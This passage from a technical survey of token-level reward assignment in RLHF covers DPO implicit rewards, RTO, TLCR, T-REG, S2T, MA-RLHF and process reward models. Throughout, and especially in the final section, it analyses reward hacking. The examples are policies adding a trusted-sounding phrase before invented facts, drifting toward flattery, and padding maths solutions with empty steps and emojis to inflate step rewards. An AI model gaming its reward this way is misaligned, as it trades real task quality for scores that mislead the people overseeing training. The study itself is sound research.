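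$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus a shaping reward, with $V^*$ as the potential. In the example, $V^*$ is 0.55 at the prompt and 0.84 after "Yes,", so "Yes," receives 0.29. The implicit reward is therefore a kind of advantage, and it is also prefix-based credit.

So for any token rewards that fit the preferences, there are log-ratios that predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. DPO uses only rewards of this form, but this doesn't limit which preferences or best policies it can represent.

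But the theorem does not show which tokens labellers cared about. Different token rewards can fit the same whole-response preferences, and DPO always learns the version that is an advantage function. If two ways of splitting reward across tokens give each response the same total, they lead to identical log-ratios, even if one rewards "Yes" and the other penalises it.

The derivation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. It also assumes that the model has reached the optimum, which is the most doubtful assumption in practice. A real model is trained on a limited number of pairs, and how it generalises from them determines which token probabilities change. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

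A negative reward also does not necessarily mean that a token is a bad choice. The implicit reward is never positive when averaged over the reference model's choices, and for the opening word in the table the average is −0.23. Stopping after "Yes, he was." gets a reward of −0.04, although nothing is wrong with the answer, because the score is slightly higher if the response goes on to flatter.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example as evidence that real models assign credit sensibly. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries picked out the changed words and gave the rest similar rewards to before. They describe the finding as qualitative and call for larger studies.

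Another of their experiments used beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. For a DPO model, this amounts to searching for responses with high total implicit reward. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often than without the search, according to GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often. This looks like over-optimisation of the implicit reward, even though the search didn't change the model's parameters.

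### Paying the implicit rewards in PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use a DPO-trained model as a source of rewards for a second model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on the preference pairs and freezes it. PPO then trains a new policy $\pi$ with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

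The first term is the implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues also add the score of a small ordinary reward model to the last token's reward, to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

Without that extra score, and with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the best policy would be the DPO model itself, so PPO could at most copy it. In general the best policy would be proportional to

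$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, training exaggerates whatever DPO learned. In the Disney example, the reference model writes one flattering answer for every nine plain ones, and the DPO model writes one for every five. The policy trained with these settings would write one for every 2.7. Zhong and colleagues recommend a small $\beta_1$ so that the implicit reward does not dominate.

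They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks a language model compares the answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

| Method | When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No reinforcement learning | 17.4 | 13.2 |
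| PPO | Ordinary score at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | RTO's rewards, all at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's rewards, at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | At every token, with the implicit total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DDPO and RTO use the same rewards and differ only in when they give them. Giving them at every token raised the score by 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other.

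RS-PPO is the most informative variant for understanding reward hacking. It gives the implicit rewards token by token and subtracts their sum at the last token, so the total equals the ordinary reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, with the running sum of implicit rewards as the potential and zero for finished responses, so by the theorem of Ng and colleagues the implicit rewards cannot change which policy is best. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from shaping and not from the change in total reward. A trainer could therefore keep most of the gain without making the implicit reward part of the goal.

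RTO also matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. A learner looking for the best response of $H$ tokens, with $A$ possible tokens at each step, may have to try all $A^H$ responses if it sees only the total reward for each. Token rewards let it skip every response whose opening tokens rule it out as the best. With two options per token, three tokens and a best response that has a probability of at least one half under an ideal policy, the number of responses it may have to try falls from 8 to 4.

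The argument assumes correct token rewards and a learner that cannot generalise from one response to another. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that total rewards are nearly as informative as step rewards when the learner already has data covering the relevant choices. The two results are compatible, but neither describes a pretrained language model very closely.

The gains were smaller when *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reran RTO on two models that were already instruction-tuned. On AlpacaEval 2, RTO scored 49.2% to DPO's 47.0% with Llama 3 8B, but 67.6% to DPO's 68.9% with Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, RTO beat DPO with both models.

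### Token labels from another language model

Whole-response preferences give the implicit reward no direct feedback on individual tokens. Some methods add this feedback by using a language model to identify which words made a response worse.

*TLCR* (2024) uses edits to label tokens for training. GPT-4 receives a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. A standard algorithm then finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old text into the new one. Removed or replaced tokens are labeled negative, new tokens positive, and the rest neutral. If GPT-4 changes "No, he wasn't" to "Yes, he was", then "No" and "wasn't" are negative, "Yes" and "was" are positive, and "he" is neutral.

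These labels train a second network, a discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given only the text before it. Neutral tokens have a target of 0.5. During PPO, each token's reward is

$$r_t = 2D(a_t \mid s_t) - 1,$$

so a token with a 95% chance of being positive earns 0.9, one with a 20% chance earns −0.6, and one that could go either way earns nothing. Earlier methods of this kind gave every token +1, −1 or 0, however confident the labelling model was.

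The experiments used Llama 2 7B and a dataset of 112,000 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. One fifth of the data was used for imitation training, two fifths for training the discriminator, and two fifths for reinforcement learning. *TLCR* reports consistent improvements across three runs over both whole-response rewards and fixed token rewards on open-ended writing benchmarks. One comparison trained ordinary PPO on GPT-4's edited responses to check whether the gain came simply from having GPT-4's text.

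The labels contain GPT-4's judgement as well as the labeller's, and GPT-4 may have guessed wrongly why the labeller preferred one response. Edits also handle omissions awkwardly, because if the rejected answer lacked a warning, GPT-4 adds one and the warning's tokens become positive, but nothing in the rejected answer becomes negative. Finally, the rewards do not have to add up to any response-level score, so the method lacks the protection against new hacks that return-preserving splits offer.

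T-REG, the method of Zhou and colleagues, needs neither a discriminator nor a stronger model. It gives the language model its own answer along with a request to rewrite it, once to make it better and once to make it worse. The model does not actually write anything. The method only measures how probable each token of the existing answer is under the two requests, $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$, and computes

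$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5.$$

If the token "No" has a probability of 0.2 when the model is asked to improve the answer and 0.6 when it is asked to make it worse, the token's reward is −0.25. The request contains the finished answer, so this is whole-text credit.

Zhou and colleagues don't trust these rewards enough to train on them alone. They keep the DPO loss and add a second term for both responses in each pair:

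$$-\alpha\, w \sum_t \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. Its weight $w$ is the model's current probability of ranking the pair wrongly, so the term shrinks as the model learns the preference. The whole-response preferences remain the main signal, and the token rewards only influence how the model distributes that signal across tokens.

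With Llama 3 8B, the extra term raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 47.0% to 50.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 35.9% to 40.3%. With Gemma 2 9B, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points. When a DPO model's implicit rewards replaced the self-generated ones, Llama scored 49.8% and 36.9%, so the source of the token rewards mattered mostly on Arena-Hard, which has harder questions. The preference pairs in these experiments came from a reward model's scores, not from people.

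The paper also shows three cases in which plain DPO gave tokens the wrong rewards. In one, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalised, and DPO rewarded an all-capitals version. In another it rewarded a wrong count of dogs, and in the third it failed to reward a correct answer of 4. T-REG got all three right. Like the altered job offer, these are chosen examples, and Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the accuracy of token rewards.

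### Updating the rewards during training

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer, and the result of that check can replace a preference. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a log-ratio model on such results. One version treats $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the solution's total log-ratio, as the probability that the solution is correct. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r)$ for a correct solution and $-\log \sigma(-r)$ for an incorrect one. Adding up the log-ratios of the tokens in a step gives a score for the step, so the model works as a process reward model without needing step labels. It outperformed the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems, and further training on step labels did not improve it.

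PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and others' *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates such a model during reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, and a program marks them right or wrong. The reward model is updated on these marks, and its token rewards then help train the policy. The cycle repeats with new solutions, so the reward model keeps changing, whereas RTO's source of token rewards stays frozen.

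Updating the reward model should make some exploits short-lived. Suppose the policy learns that "Let us verify this carefully" gets a high reward and starts adding it to wrong solutions. The program marks those solutions wrong, and the next update lowers their total reward, whereas a frozen reward model would keep rewarding the phrase.

However, the correction can only be as good as the marks. If the phrase also appears in many correct solutions, its reward may rise again. A wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer also still counts as correct. With human preferences, updating the token rewards would require new judgements of the policy's latest responses. If an ordinary reward model supplies those judgements, the updated token rewards will inherit its mistakes.

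### Rewards that follow the wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, the usual kind, which add a scoring layer to a language model. Even when both kinds start from the same language model and use the same preferences and loss, implicit models often rank new responses less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues trace this to a heavier reliance on particular tokens.

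Their analysis looks at how one training step on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics simple, it holds the network's internal states fixed and lets only the final layer learn. For an explicit model, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at the end of a response, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The reward rises if the new response's state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Internal states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should also get a higher reward, even if the two share no words.

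For an implicit model, the change in a new response's reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from that response and one from a training response. Each term includes a coefficient that is positive if the two tokens are identical and often negative if they are different but plausible in each other's place. Learning to prefer one wording can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

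A one-word answer shows why. Suppose the model learns from a single pair that "Yes" is better than "No", and training raises the raw output for "Yes" by 1 and lowers that for "No" by 1. With $\beta = 1$:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.51 |
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.51 |

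The raw outputs for "Correct" and "Wrong" did not change. Their probabilities fell equally, and only because "Yes" took a larger share of the total. The model now scores "Correct" one point below "Yes" and no higher than "Wrong".

Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses, fixed internal states and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the internal states separate good answers from bad ones. Real networks adjust their internal states during training, so in practice the theorem describes a tendency rather than a certainty.

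A controlled experiment found the tendency in full-length responses. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models and then paraphrased the responses. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank paraphrases in the wrong order, as the negative coefficients would suggest.

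The gap was smaller on realistic data. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters learned from UltraFeedback or from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. For the chat data, GPT-4.1 changed the wording by paraphrasing the test responses or translating them into French or Spanish. For mathematics, the change in wording came from using a different set of mathematics solutions. The average accuracies were:

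| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did much worse on reworded mathematics, but they did 10 points better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that advantage and leave it to future work.

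An implicit reward model is also a language model, but they found that having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them doesn't explain why it does worse than an explicit one. They trained both kinds to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of them on new examples, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct one. Further experiments showed that the use of intermediate tokens or a reference model doesn't explain the gap either.

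Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found this weakness, but not its cause, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. Neither kind had a clear advantage on new examples from the training source, but the explicit models won more than 90% of the comparisons on data from other sources. Across five such settings, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

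The two studies' results conflict on changes of subject. This may be because Lin and colleagues mostly moved between chat and summary datasets, where the wording may change more than the task, while Razin and colleagues moved from chat to mathematics and code.

### Wording as a target for reward hacking

A reward that depends on wording lets the policy raise its score easily. Suppose careful answers in the preference data often include "according to official records", and labellers prefer them because they are accurate. If the implicit reward attaches to the phrase, a policy can raise its score by adding the phrase before an invented date. A model that had learned to reward accuracy would not give a higher score for this.

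Reinforcement learning makes this more likely to matter because the policy's wording drifts away from the preference data during training, and implicit models perform worst relative to explicit ones when wording changes. Token-level rewards also credit the phrase as soon as it appears, so PPO can find it without a good critic. RTO's ordinary reward model and KL penalty both limit how far the policy can go, and in RS-PPO the phrase can raise the total reward only if the ordinary reward model also favors it. Explicit models have crude biases too, such as favoring common tokens or length, so they differ from implicit models in degree.

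The experiments on wording measure how well reward models rank fixed responses, not what a policy would do to raise its score. Lin and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this in training. They had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write new responses, used one of the reward models to choose the preferred ones, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval result rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's choices and to 11.1% with the implicit model's. The implicit model's choices led to a smaller improvement, but quality did not fall, so this is not evidence of hacking.

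Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect queries to train a 7-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. Its accuracy on sampled queries peaked and then fell, while the implicit reward it gave to its own queries kept rising. By the end, the queries were 27% longer, and the share that would not run had risen from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one failed query, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data received an exceptionally high implicit reward. When the training examples included written reasoning before each query, the implicit reward levelled off along with accuracy, and the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

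This shows that implicit rewards can be badly wrong on individual tokens during training. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an explicit reward model for comparison, so the result does not show that implicit rewards are easier to exploit than explicit ones. The wrong token was also not a familiar phrase that the model had learned to overvalue. A direct test would be to learn both kinds of reward from the same preferences, train the same policy on each with PPO, and have people judge the responses at several distances from the reference model. Adding an RS-PPO run would show whether fixing the total removes any extra exploitation.

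## Tokens, phrases or sentences: how finely to split the reward

Zhong and colleagues got better results when RTO gave rewards at every token than at the end of each sentence. Other researchers have had more success with phrases or sentences. A token is often only part of a word. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists "Brit", "cod" and "redd" among the tokens of Llama 3.1. A left-to-right reward model has to score such a fragment before the rest of the word arrives. People don't judge text token by token either. Even the annotators who marked errors for Wu and colleagues and for CH-Wang and colleagues seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.

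A small calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a method estimates the credit of every token, and each estimate has an independent random error with variance $s^2$. Averaging the estimates over a unit of $m$ tokens cuts the variance to $s^2/m$, but every token in the unit then gets the same credit. If the true credits within a unit have variance $w_m^2$, the average squared error per token is

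$$\frac{s^2}{m} + w_m^2.$$

Take a response with five sentences of 20 tokens each. Suppose the true credits vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 within a sentence, and the sentence averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.15:

| Unit | Error with poor estimates ($s = 0.3$) | Error with good estimates ($s = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| Sentence | 0.0145 | 0.0101 |
| Whole response | 0.0334 | 0.0325 |

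Tokens are the best unit for assigning reward when the estimates are good. If the noise in the estimates is at least as large as the true differences between a sentence's tokens, splitting the sentence doesn't help, and whole sentences are the best unit.

In some methods, the errors in token credits depend on each other. RED's credit for a token is the difference between two prefix scores, and when these credits are summed over a sentence, all the scores except the first and last cancel. The credit of a 20-token sentence therefore has about the same error as the credit of one token, while the sentence's true contribution is probably larger. In a plain policy gradient, RED's prefix scores act only as baselines, so switching to sentences only changes which scores are used as baselines. A score at a full stop is probably more reliable than one in the middle of a word.

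Noise can also come from how the language model is trained. Many projects use LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small additions to it. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that these additions may change token probabilities too little for credit based on those changes to be meaningful. When a method rescales such credits to add up to 1, they can end up almost equal or concentrated on a few arbitrary tokens.

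Noise can also be a reason to work with individual tokens. *TIS-DPO* starts from a theorem that preference labels become less reliable as token rewards within a response vary more, so it weights each token separately.

### Bargaining over a fixed score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that stable training matters more than precise credit. Their method, S2T, divides the reward model's score among sentences, then lets the reward vary within limits between the tokens of each sentence. It needs no new labels and leaves the reward model unchanged.

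S2T first measures how much each sentence influences the score. It does this by testing at most three variants of the sentence, each with one word deleted, though the paper describes this as replacing the sentence with alternatives. Each deletion changes the score by some amount $\Delta R$ and changes the sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, by $\delta$. A regression then finds an influence vector $v_i$ for sentence $i$ such that $\langle v_i, \delta\rangle$ is close to $\Delta R$. Three deletions are too few to determine a vector with thousands of entries, so the estimate depends heavily on the regression's penalty for large values.

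The sentences then "bargain" over the score, using a rule based on John Nash's theory of how to divide a joint gain. Each sentence has a positive coefficient $\beta_i$ and a utility

$$u_i = \sum_j \beta_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle.$$

The method adjusts the coefficients until $u_i\beta_i = 1$ for every sentence, and gives each sentence the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$. The shares are positive, and they add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same.

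With two sentences, the rule divides the score in proportion to the lengths of their influence vectors, so lengths of 0.6 and 0.3 give shares of two thirds and one third. With more sentences, those that influence the score in the same direction get a larger share. If three sentences have vectors of equal length, two with identical vectors would get 37% each and an unrelated one would get 26%.

A large share means that a sentence strongly affects the score, for better or worse. The travel answer with correct opening hours and an invented price has a total of −0.5, so both sentences get a negative reward, as they would with ABC.

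A small network, trained along with the language model, next divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Multiplying the two shares gives a weight $w_t$ for each token. In practice, S2T does not pay token rewards at all. It takes one advantage $A$ for the whole response and scales it:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\kappa) + \kappa\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\kappa$ is a mixing weight and the clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and limits of 0.5 and 2, a token with three times the average weight has its advantage multiplied by 1.5, and one with a tenth of the average weight has its advantage multiplied by 0.75.

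The guarantees for return-preserving splits do not cover this formula, because clipping can change the total and the baseline inside $A$ now has a different weight for each token, so it no longer cancels.

### What S2T gained

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with LoRA and PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They tested standard PPO, the full method, a sentence-only version that treats all tokens in a sentence alike, and a token-only version that gives every sentence an equal share of the reward.

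In the run the paper plots, the full method ended with the highest reward and moved furthest from the reference model. Token-only came next on both measures, followed by sentence-only and standard PPO. Averaged over three runs, the KL divergence between steps 5,000 and 6,000 was 0.0090 for token-only, 0.0084 for the full method, 0.0062 for sentence-only and 0.0052 for standard PPO. Token-only is slightly above the full method here, but the gap is much smaller than the reported spread of almost 0.003.

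Chen and colleagues consider the extra distance productive, because the reward rose with it and training did not collapse. But this reward is the proxy, which also rises during over-optimisation. The four methods ranked in the same order on reward and distance, so the full method may simply have moved further along the same path in the same number of steps. Early in training, sentence-only earned more reward than token-only at a smaller distance from the reference model, which is a more useful finding.

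The extra distance would be a warning if the answers had become worse. Two judges compared the full method's answers with those of each alternative. The table gives wins and losses in percent, and the rest were ties:

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini as judge | 7B reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 53.0 to 36.5 | 51.1 to 39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 to 38.0 | 48.7 to 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 to 43.1 | 45.8 to 44.1 |
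| Sentence-only | 54.5 to 35.4 | 49.5 to 44.6 |
| Token-only | 48.6 to 41.6 | 52.2 to 43.5 |

So there is no sign that the full method drifted far enough to make its answers worse than standard PPO's. But both judges are models, and the 7B judge belongs to the same family as the training reward model, so it may share some of that model's mistakes.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the token-only version came closer to the full method than the sentence-only version did, but with the 7B model as the judge, the order was reversed. These results don't establish that splitting the reward by sentence produces better final answers than splitting it by token.

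The bargaining itself seems to add little. In a separate comparison with standard PPO, the full method won 53.3% to 38.3%, while a version that gave every sentence an equal share won 51.4% to 38.8%. Training with S2T took 81.5% longer per step than standard PPO, and nearly all of the extra time went into measuring each sentence's influence.

### Grouping tokens into phrases

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens without splitting the score. The language model still generates one token at a time, but PPO treats each group as a single decision, called a macro action, with one advantage and one probability ratio. By default, a group is a fixed number of consecutive tokens, such as five, even if it ends in the middle of a word. Chai, Sun and colleagues also tried random lengths, grammatical phrases, and stretches of text that become steadily more predictable.

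They attribute the benefit partly to lower variance, because a response contains fewer decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the log-probability of a group is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If every token gets the same score, a plain policy gradient therefore gives the same update however the tokens are grouped. The gain must come from other parts of PPO. If groups of five count as single steps, a token 100 places from the end is 20 steps away, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ the prediction error at the last step reaches it with a weight of 36% instead of 0.6%. Clipping also takes effect sooner, because five tokens that each become 5% more probable raise the group's probability ratio to 1.28, past the usual limit of 1.2.

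On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the method needed about 1,700 updates to reach the reward-model score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. People preferred its summaries to PPO's in 74% of 50 comparisons, and those of a 7-billion-parameter model in 69%. In dialogue the figures were only 52% and 56%. In programming, the method raised the larger model's first-attempt success rate from 7.0% to 9.5%.

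Yin and colleagues instead train a reward model that scores phrases, using only whole-response preferences. A new segment begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. "Mickey Mouse", for example, would probably be one segment, because the second word is easy to predict from the first. The method spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens. During reward-model training, a response's score is the average of its segment rewards. PPO then maximises their sum, so the response's score does not determine the total reward.

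They trained Phi-3-mini with four different units. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Unit | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 1,940 |

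On AlpacaEval 2, sentence rewards beat whole-response rewards only before the adjustment for length, so the gain may come from longer answers. With two other models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks, and segment rewards beat token rewards. Very short segments did worse than segments of about three to seven words.

In one example, a response about earthquakes repeated the same sentence several times. The token-level model still gave high rewards to parts of the repeated text, while the segment-level model gave the repetitions consistently low rewards.

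Other design choices mattered at least as much as the unit. Yin and colleagues rescale each reward according to its position in the response, because typical rewards differ between the beginning and the end. With simpler scaling or none, the length-adjusted result for segments fell from 31.1% to between 17% and 20%. Scoring the segments with an ordinary reward model gave 14.4%, and the answers shrank to 691 characters, which fits the earlier evidence that these models score unfinished text poorly.

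*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains a reward model that scores each sentence by the change in the prefix score from the sentence's start to its end, multiplied by a learned weight. If all the weights were equal, the changes would add up to an ordinary whole-response score, apart from a constant for the prompt, so training would be the same as usual. With learned weights, the model did 2.7% better than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two responses.

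### Unstable training is not reward hacking

Chen and colleagues also tested their methods at higher learning rates, which make each update larger, going from the original $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to as much as $10^{-5}$. Over the first 500 updates, token-only moved away from the reference model fastest, and its training measures fluctuated most. Standard PPO and sentence-only generally stayed closest to it. Another test used a KL coefficient of 0.1. They call this setting stricter, but the default was 0.15, and a smaller coefficient normally means a weaker penalty.

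In one run at the highest learning rate, ABC and SCAR collapsed while S2T remained stable. With ABC and SCAR, the language model kept moving away from the reference model while its reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapses to noise in very fine credit, but S2T also limits how much any token's weight can differ from the average, which may explain its stability just as well. They describe their token-only version, which has the same limits, as erratic at this learning rate but don't report a similar collapse.

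Whatever the cause, this was not reward hacking, because the proxy reward fell. A model exploiting its reward model can have smooth training curves.

Chai and colleagues encountered both instability and reward hacking. Their 7-billion-parameter summariser was unstable with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and became more stable at 0.01. A weaker penalty normally makes hacking easier, so hacking probably didn't cause the instability. On a question-answering task, the model began to repeat tokens, which inflated its score, and they stopped training early.

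Collapse can also come from a part of the algorithm unrelated to credit. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, traced collapses in GRPO to its separate probability ratio for each token. They replaced these with one ratio per response, on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The principle applies to the ratios and does not rule out token-level credit. One version of their method allows a different advantage for every token. *PRPO* (2026) attributes early collapse in training on step rewards alone to rewards that fluctuate and push the model in conflicting directions.

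Chen and colleagues assess stability by tracking the KL divergence, swings in the training objective, the spread of reward-model scores and changes in the randomness of the model's choices. None of these measures whether the answers are good, so a model that had learned to flatter every user could do well on all of them. Lowering the learning rate may prevent a collapse, but it would probably only delay the flattery, and a stable run can last long enough for the model to learn it thoroughly.

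### Does a single score invite hacking?

Chen and colleagues also argue that scoring whole responses increases the risk of reward hacking. If the critic predicts values close to zero, the advantages of nearly all tokens have the same sign as the final score, so an update pushes those tokens in the same direction. They infer that a few tokens or patterns with a large effect on the reward model can dominate training.

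The premise is plausible early in PPO training and always holds in the usual form of GRPO, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Pushing every token equally spreads credit over the whole response instead of concentrating it on a few patterns. A pattern comes to dominate when it keeps appearing in higher-scoring responses, so which patterns dominate depends on what the reward model favours. In the Disney example, a return-preserving split based on prefix scores left the compliment's lead unchanged, and faster learning could make the flattery appear sooner.

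S2T would not remove the supposed cause either. Its weights are never negative, so all the tokens in a response still move in the same direction, though by different amounts.

When credit is noisy, a model can learn bad habits by chance, such as using a pointless phrase that appeared in several good responses. Such a phrase need not raise the proxy reward, and more samples should correct the mistake. But if the reward model scores a phrase too highly, more samples would only reinforce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S2T cannot correct a reward model that scores undesirable responses highly.

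The best evidence for their claim comes from Chai and colleagues, who varied how many tokens were grouped into one action on the summarisation task. Treating the entire summary as one action gave the highest reward-model score, but GPT-4 rated summaries from groups of five tokens higher for relevance, coherence and consistency. That looks like over-optimisation, but the versions were not compared at equal reward-model scores, so the whole-summary version may have been optimised further. GPT-4 is also a weak substitute for human judges, since it agreed with them on only 58% of comparisons between summaries from the 2-billion-parameter models.

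## How models exploit step rewards whose total is not fixed

Process reward models (PRMs) score each step of a written solution. Their scores mostly come from step labels or model judges and not from splitting a preference score, so there is no original total for them to add up to. In the usual set-up, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, training maximises the expected sum of the step rewards:

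$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big].$$

$R_k$ is the reward for step $k$, and $K$ is the number of steps, which the model chooses during training. If an unnecessary step earns 0.9, ten of them earn 9. The model can therefore earn more reward without getting closer to an answer, like the learner that rode its bicycle in circles.

### A solution worth 146 points

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths questions. In one version, the only reward came from a program that checked the final answer. A second version added a learned model's prediction of whether the whole solution was correct, and a third instead added a PRM's score at the end of every step. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned at most 1.

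To label the steps, a larger model continued each partial solution eight times, and the latest step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the competition problems in MATH. The answer check alone raised this to 30.6%, and adding the whole-solution prediction made no difference. With the PRM, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

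The model had learned to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or emojis and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The response earned a return of 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps even if the answer was right. Six empty steps that score 0.9 each are worth more than a correct answer.

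The high scores may not be mistakes. "Find known numbers" does no harm, and the model can still reach the right answer after it, so the labelling rule counts it as correct. A perfect PRM trained on such labels would probably score it highly too. The problem comes from adding up the scores, because every harmless step then raises the total, whether or not the solution needs it. Even a step that scores 0.12 raises the total.

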